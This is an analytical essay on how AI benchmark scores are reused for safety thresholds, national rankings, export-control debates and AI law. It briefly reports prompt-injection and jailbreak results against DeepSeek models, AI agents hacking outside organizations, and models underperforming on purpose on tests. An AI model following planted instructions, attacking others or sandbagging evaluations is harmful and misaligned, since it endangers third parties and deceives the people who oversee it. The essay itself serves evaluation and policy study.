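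The better argument is that companies should treat the two possible mistakes differently. A company that adds safeguards because of a rough measure and turns out to be wrong has lost some time and money and can remove them, but wrongly leaving them out on the same basis may cause permanent harm. A long horizon or a fast trend can therefore justify precautions even with wide error bars, while a claim that a model is safely below a threshold needs much stronger evidence.

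By that standard, Anthropic was right to declare its threshold met without waiting for a test. But a rule that depends on what a company expects works only if outsiders can check that expectation. Another company with the same data could expect less and do nothing, and outsiders could not show it was wrong while the best evidence is redacted. Naam, who doubts that the acceleration is as large as METR estimates, wants Anthropic to publish the data for a similar reason.

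## Ranking countries by the scores of their AI models

Governments also use benchmarks to judge which country is ahead in AI. Officials and journalists credit a model's score to the company that built it and then to the country where that company is based. A country's place usually depends on its single best model and doesn't measure the abilities of the people who live there. This differs from Brigham's ranking of nationalities by their recruits' scores, which he thought was a test of whole peoples. A national ranking of AI models still needs evidence that the test is a fair comparison and that the score is relevant to the decision.

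### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and downloads of its models rose sharply. That July, in his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI has since changed its name slightly, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) calls it CAISSI.

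NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first results, from September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

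The differences in security were much bigger. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their material. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

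Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim depends on which American model one has in mind. That December, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with scores for several of the earlier models alongside it:

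| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 63.0% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7% | 77.7% | 82.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
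| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks but higher than gpt-oss on six. The comparison with gpt-oss is the natural one for a company that wants to run a model on its own computers, because DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss, while GPT-5 is available only as a service.

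Lutnick's second claim doesn't follow from the gap in ability, because a model's ability doesn't determine how safe it is. The security results are relevant to the claim, but they only showed that one company's models, DeepSeek's, were easy to hijack in 2025. That weakness isn't common to all Chinese models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

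The choice of American models also affects the safety comparison. Hansen (2025), a reporter at MeriTalk, noted that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok would not have changed which country had the most capable model, but it might have made the American models look less safe as a group.

NIST describes CAISI as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so CAISI isn't a neutral examiner. But it has published results that don't serve that aim. In 2026, for example, it found that DeepSeek's next major model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

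### How the weights decide the order

To say that one country is ahead overall, somebody has to turn many scores into one. A composite index does this by combining a model's scores on several benchmarks, most simply as a weighted average:

index = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + (weight₃ × score₃), where the weights add up to 1

Suppose that two models take three benchmarks:

| | Coding | Science | Office work | Index with equal weights | Index with coding at 60%, the others at 20% |
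|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 66.7 | 64 |

Model B leads when the benchmarks count equally, and Model A leads when coding counts for 60 percent. A software company has a good reason to prefer the second weighting, but someone who wants to know which country is ahead has no obvious reason to prefer either.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes one of the most widely cited indices. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine evaluations, mainly in English, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, for an overall index of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same index but twice the science score.

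In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) called its index a "synthesis metric for developers", so it is meant to help people choose a model. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets different weights for fields such as law or finance, based on how often each ability comes up in the work.

The company also revises the main index as benchmarks become outdated. Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had 61 points, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 51.5, according to copies of the old scores on lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). On June 16, under the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them 56, 43 and 44. The American model's lead over Kimi had grown from 7 points to 13, and the two Chinese models had changed places. The new version may well be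 the better test, but anyone who compared the two sets of figures as a measure of national progress would have thought that Moonshot had fallen much further behind in two weeks.

Some Chinese commentators object to the weights themselves. 网易's *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), whose title says that American leaderboards have badly hurt Chinese AI, criticizes the Vals Index. The index covers finance, coding, law and tax, and weights them by their share of the American economy. Manufacturing makes up 26.6 percent of China's economy but none of the index. In one question, a model has to use an American health insurer's filings to work out whether the insurer owes its customers a refund. Translating the question into Chinese doesn't make it useful to a Chinese insurer, which works under different rules.

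On the Vals Index, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max leads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.66 percent to 60.88. On CKII, a new index of Chinese office work, Kimi leads by 49.93 to 44.58. The objection is sound, and it resembles Reed's objection to using Binet's scale at Ellis Island. But the article promotes CKII, whose founder is in the model evaluation and data labelling business, and its example compares two Chinese models, so it doesn't show that American models would do worse on Chinese work.

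### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI's own index does not average percentages. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that together best fit the results. The method can therefore place models on one scale even if they took somewhat different tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works on the same principle, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI publishes the index's data table, which lists the country of the organization behind each model, so a reader can easily turn it into a ranking of countries.

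On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's own results had shown V4 roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about two months.

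CAISI's table shows how both figures could come from honest measurements. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks, by between one and five points. It trailed by 14 points on hacking, 17 on abstract reasoning puzzles, 5 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another language. Simple averages of these percentages give:

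| | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All five domains, equally weighted | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| Science and mathematics only | 87.6 | 89.2 |

A lead of 460 points should give GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of success on every task. But in CAISI's table, GPT-5.5's odds are about five times V4's on hacking, 1.5 times V4's on SWE-bench Verified, and equal to V4's on one of the mathematics contests. Averaging over easy and hard tasks pulls these ratios toward one, but probably not by such different amounts, so a single number describes this pair of models poorly.

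DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, and a developer has an incentive to choose flattering ones. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which addresses the charge that it picked them to make V4 look bad. But committing in advance doesn't justify counting abstract puzzles as a fifth of a country's ability in AI.

By July, CAISI had changed its benchmarks. The results table in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds a hacking benchmark and omits abstract puzzles, where V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most points. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a six-month-old American model, GPT-5.2. The drop in the gap from eight months to six may be real progress, but it could partly come from the change of benchmarks. Both evaluations also included SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped using in February.

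Private benchmarks such as PortBench avoid most of the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. V4's deficit may be larger on PortBench because that test separates middling models from strong ones better, rather than because DeepSeek trained V4 for public tests. An American model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, close to V4's 74 and 44.

### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

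Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. On July 20, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". On July 24, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on a joint assessment by the American center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

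In that assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

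These results and the analysts' view can both be right, since the assessment covered only hacking. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the China specialist Chris McGuire contrasted the assessment with Moonshot's claim. The assessment is good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking, but not that it was behind at everything else. The assessors also estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the Chrome tasks alone, and did not name the American models.

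The American models had their outer layer of safeguards switched off during the tests. This is the right way to find out what American developers can build, but it overstates the advantage of a criminal who uses an American model, because the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when tested, and Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights.

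UK AISI had also compared models that anyone can download with closed ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability.

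### One ability or several

A single scale makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject usually did well in the others. He proposed that every test draws partly on a general factor, g:

score = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test

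If scores are on a standard scale and the tests' specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the shared factor. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations and helps researchers judge how many shared factors they need. In people, one general factor typically accounts for somewhat under half of the differences in scores on a varied set of tests.

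Psychologists mostly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause. It could come from a single property of the brain, from tests that draw on many of the same smaller abilities, or from skills that help each other develop. A general factor describes differences among the people tested and, like the army tests' correlations, can't show why two groups have different averages.

AI models show an even stronger general factor. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, counting the same model at different effort settings separately. Scores on every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores.

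Much of this probably comes from differences in release date. Newer models usually have more data, more computing power and better training methods, which raise all their scores together. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of release date cut the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error on that drop included zero. So a comparison of two countries' best models partly measures which country's model was released more recently.

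Zhu tested in two ways whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something other benchmarks miss. The first was a structural test, in which the four did not form a factor of their own after Zhu adjusted for release date. In the second, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using first their simple average and then three factors. The average explained 77 percent of the variation in the four work benchmarks, and the three factors explained 81 percent.

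The tests disagree partly because a sample of 96 can reveal a new factor only if it is fairly large, while small patterns can improve a prediction. The improvement was modest, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, so the patterns that the average missed were not specific to paid work. The result suggests that an index can detect a large gap between countries' models but is a weak basis for claims about a small one.

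Models with nearly the same index score can differ widely in the quality of their work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but in Epoch AI's November 2026 study of its own staff's work, where the staff graded the models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 82 percent. The study covers only one organization's work, so it doesn't prove that Fable is better in general. But both models are American, and a 17-point difference between two models with nearly the same index score is a reason to be careful about small gaps between countries.

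### What a gap can show about export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both supporters and critics of the restrictions cite the gap between the two countries' models. Supporters can treat a large gap as evidence that the controls are working and a small one as a reason to tighten them. Critics can treat a large gap as evidence that China is no threat and a small one as evidence that the controls have failed. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. He estimated that its V3 model performed close to the level of American models 7 to 10 months older.

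Chinese experts tend to describe the gap as small, but not all of them think it has closed. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts it at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, thinks Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. The Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie says China still has to catch up in high-end chips.

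The same article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was around 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent in March and called it "effectively closed". The two groups were evidently measuring different things, since Bloomberg's estimate was still 9 percent two months after Stanford's.

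Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not reveal what the controls did:

effect of the controls = gap with the controls − gap there would have been without them

The effect of chip export controls is the difference between how far Chinese models lag now and how far they would lag without the controls, but only the current lag can be observed. If it is eight months and would have been two without the controls, they have added six months. If it would have been eight months anyway, they have had no effect. It might even have been ten months without them, if the shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and then the controls would have shortened the lag by two months.

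A gap in months also depends on how fast American models are improving:

lag in months = gap in ability ÷ American progress per month

By CAISI's figures, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4, or roughly 58 a month. If American progress doubled to 115 points a month, a 460-point gap would shrink from eight months to four, even though Chinese models would be just as far behind in ability. METR found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, so the British institute could have found a narrower gap in 2026 even if the difference in ability had stayed the same or grown.

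Better evidence about the controls would come from their direct effects on developers, such as training runs that companies cancelled or delayed for lack of chips, or differences in progress between Chinese companies with more and less access to chips. Yu gave evidence of this kind when he complained that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each.

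If Chinese developers use distillation, training their models on the output of American ones, the gap may stay small even if the chip controls work as intended. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has acknowledged that its training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its own model may have indirectly gained some of their knowledge this way. DeepSeek also said that it had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining.

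The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. That is plausible, because a model trained on another model's ordinary answers might pick up less of that model's skill at long attacks. But the scores would look the same if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. To tell the difference, investigators would need records of who queried the American models and what went into Kimi K3's training data.

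The comparison between countries hardly matters for some decisions. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the assessors concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if given initial access. A government deciding how urgently such businesses should improve their security can use that finding without knowing how many months separate Kimi K3 from an American model.

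## Benchmarks as evidence in AI law

A politician can cite a ranking of AI models without having to defend it, but once a law attaches duties to a measurement, companies can dispute the measurement, and the law's exact wording matters. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions benchmarks in several places but never requires a model to reach a particular score.

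### What the AI Act requires, permits and encourages

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". This covers large-scale harm, such as a chemical attack or AI escaping human control. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". A model also enters it if the Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

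Under the article, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission must update this figure and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary".

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the condition. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also itself designate a model as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in an annex. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, capabilities (including benchmark results), and number of users. The Commission must consider all of these, but the annex gives them no weights, so a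 high benchmark score need not lead to designation.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers a separate class, high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, and their makers must declare how accurate they are. The article requires the Commission only to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks.

| | Requires | Permits | Encourages |
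|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | Extra duties for models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Benchmarks as one of the tools for judging capabilities | |
| Article 52 and Annex XIII | Notice within two weeks; the Commission to weigh all the criteria | Companies to contest the classification; the Commission to designate models | |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, and declared accuracy figures | | Development of benchmarks |

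Even specialists blur these categories. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a significant role in complying with Article 15 and call them fundamental to classifying general-purpose models. The paper may prove right on both points, but the Act also lets regulators rely on benchmarks much less.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. These models are therefore the norm group, and the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better one. Read literally, the definition could let a model drop out of the high-impact class because its competitors improved, even though it could still do everything that had made it dangerous.

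The same recital states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. This comes close to requiring validation. But predictions of systemic risk have the same problem as companies' safety thresholds, because there are no catastrophes to check them against.

### A benchmark threshold on paper

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model as posing systemic risk on benchmark evidence. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions from the Commission's AI Office in August, so some models are already in that class. But a company whose model has passed 10^25 operations can put it in the class by sending a notice, without anyone looking at a benchmark.

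The Commission has a proposal for using benchmarks. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggested combining scores on tests such as MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (short programming problems) into a composite index. The weights would come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination that best captures how models differ across all the tests. Regulators would choose a reference model and base the cut-off on its results. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended that an expert group oversee the choice of tests, that the method be updated every six months, and that precautions be taken against companies whose models underperform on purpose.

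Leaving the cut-off to regulators was right, because how much risk to accept is not a statistical question. The weights are more of a problem, because this method gives a test more weight if its scores rise and fall with those on the other tests, whether or not it is informative about danger. In the American government's tests, for example, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were almost level on MMLU-Pro but far apart at hacking. An index made mostly of knowledge tests would give the two models nearly equal scores, which would mislead a regulator worried about cyberattacks.

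### Counting operations instead

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. A regulator can make this estimate before training begins, which no benchmark allows. The compute figure also stays the same if a model fails a test on purpose.

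The total is harder to calculate than the formula suggests because Recital 111 includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A company therefore has to decide how much to attribute to each model, and outsiders can't easily check its decision.

The bigger weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations in August 2024 with far fewer two years later:

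10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

That is less than 3 percent of the threshold. The estimate is rough, but even at a much slower rate, capable models would fall below a fixed threshold within a few years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so some of the most capable models in the world may fall outside those states' definition of a frontier model, though they may still have exceeded the EU's threshold. California also counts later fine-tuning, so fewer models may fall below its threshold if Kaplan's figures left that out. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator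 who relied on them would have put models in the wrong class.

Kaplan still thinks compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his figures, because companies also use compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and a threshold on the compute used to train one model probably excludes most of those experiments.

Which way the threshold should move depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. But the Act's definition implies that it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, in which case the threshold may have to rise when cheaper chips let many ordinary developers pass it. Recital 111 gives both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjusting the figure, but doesn't mention that they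 can call for opposite changes.

Compute is best used as a first filter, just as the Florida school district used a short test to decide which children should take a full one. The Act mostly treats it this way. A company can contest the classification of a harmless model that is over the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that is under it. A missed dangerous model is harder to correct, because the company has little reason to report it and the Commission would have to notice it by itself. A high benchmark score would be most useful there, as a reason to look more closely at a model below the threshold.

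### What the Code of Practice adds

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider's main duties include evaluating it, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reducing risks and reporting serious incidents (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

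The Code treats benchmarks as one method among several, including simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Signatories must also run open-ended tests for risks that no existing question covers. They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, and they must guard against models that underperform on purpose. They must also consider whether results will hold outside the test. This is much closer to what psychologists mean by validation than anything in the Act's own articles.

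Under the Code, each signatory defines its own measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what its models can do, and decides in advance which levels it will accept. This gives companies' own safety thresholds some legal force, though a company can easily meet a threshold that it has set too loosely. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, but there are exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

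The Code also covers who inside the company handles the results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Binet and Simon had worried about doctors who ran an institution and also judged whether its pupils had improved. A company has the same problem if the team releasing a model also certifies its safety, and assigning assurance to someone else would reduce it.

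### The Joint Research Centre's warning

The most thorough criticism of benchmarks as legal evidence comes from Eriksson and her co-authors, who work at the Commission's scientific advice body, the Joint Research Centre, but wrote in their own names. They sorted the faults of AI benchmarks into nine groups after reviewing about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of which appeared in 2023 or later.

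Some of the faults make a score wrong. In one study, a model that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays was recognizing the drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed the images with drains. In another study, from 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems posted online before September 5, 2021, but none posted later, which suggests that it remembered the answers.

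Other faults make it hard to check whether a score is wrong. In one study, only 4 of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results. In another, developers reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests for only 9 of 30 models. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one.

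The review can't show how common these faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations, and kept only works mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. But a regulator can be careful about a particular benchmark without knowing how good benchmarks are on average, and a catalog of known faults helps with that.

They advise regulators not to use benchmarks as the only or main assurance that a model is safe. They also advise against choosing benchmarks by how often researchers cite them, because a benchmark can become standard when the model introduced alongside it becomes popular. They want a standard way to assess whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a regulatory use, though they don't think everyone has to use the same tests. This is good advice, but they leave the design of such a method to later work.

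They are also optimistic that AI can have safety assurances like those for cars and drugs. The comparison with drugs is somewhat too hopeful, because a drug stays the same after approval, while developers replace their AI models every few months.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluations, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

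The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the AI Act's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the advocacy group Pour Demain of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts can help and may alert the Commission to models it should designate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

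The amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the institute's *Article 15*, the accuracy requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time, though some press coverage refers simply to a delay of the AI Act.

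The first serious use of those powers concerns incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked the two companies how many incidents there were and how they have changed their risk assessments. An incident is better evidence than a test score that a model can cause a certain harm, but that evidence is available only after the harm has occurred.

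Uuk also summarizes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups complain that the Act's strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They have a strong case, because a company currently counts its own computing operations, runs many of its own tests and sets its own cut-offs.

### California, New York and Congress

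American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, and how they involve outside evaluators. When they release such a model, they must also publish a summary of the test results.

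SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation or define who is qualified to do one. It also does not bar a developer from releasing a model after a bad result. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer breaking its own framework or making false statements about the risks. A developer with a permissive framework could therefore publish an alarming result and release the model legally, though customers and journalists would at least know about the result.

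New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. The act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it doesn't require models to achieve a particular score.

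News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy run the tests. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would prohibit companies from deploying the largest models without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Under the bill as introduced, a company would have to submit to the tests but would not have to pass them. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules.

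Anthropic circulated its own proposal in Congress in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to change that wording.

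Evaluators' lack of a license matters if companies choose and pay them, because an evaluator who finds too many problems may lose the work. Licensing could set minimum standards of skill and independence, but a licensed evaluator would still get poor results from a bad benchmark.

The burden of proof may matter even more, as it did when two judges disagreed about the same IQ tests. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold belongs in the strictest class unless the company shows otherwise. Anthropic's draft would put the burden on the government, which would have to prove the much harder claim that a catastrophe is imminent. A benchmark score could hardly ever prove that, since it measures what a model can do under test conditions, not what anyone is about to do with it. A court might reasonably accept the same score as grounds for ordering more tests or a short delay.

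## What the historical and AI cases share and where they differ

A score that justifies ordering more tests may not justify a ban, so whether a test is good evidence depends on the decision. In four historical cases people gave an intelligence test a new use, and in five recent ones they did the same with AI benchmarks:

| Case | Intended use | New use | Evidence for the new use | Stated caveats | Consequence |
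|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binet's scale at Ellis Island | Finding Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes | Diagnosing adult immigrants as feebleminded | News of five immigrants, all doing well | Binet: a result describes the child's present state only. Goddard: his rates do not cover immigrants in general | Alarming headlines, and perhaps some deportations |
| US Army tests | Sorting recruits | Ranking nationalities and races | Group averages that schooling and time in the country could explain | The testers: not meant for civilian use | Respectability for immigration quotas that Congress probably wanted anyway |
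| IQ tests in California schools | Sorting pupils, with norms mostly from white children | Placing Black and Mexican American children in special classes | Scores predicted school marks, not benefit from the classes | A critic, Sánchez: the norms did not fit Mexican American children | Dead-end classes for many children, then court limits |
| Wonderlic test at Duke Power | Measuring general intelligence quickly | Deciding who could move to better jobs | None | None from the company | Black workers kept out of better jobs until they won in court |
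| SWE-bench Verified | Comparing models at fixing software | Helping to judge whether a model is dangerous | A plausible link between coding and acting alone | OpenAI: narrow, probably contaminated, one of several tests | A part in risk assessments, until OpenAI gave up on it |
| Medical exam questions | Encouraging systems that find facts and reason | Claiming that a chatbot can advise patients | Scores did not predict how well users did | Google: answers still worse than clinicians' | Misplaced trust in chatbots' advice |
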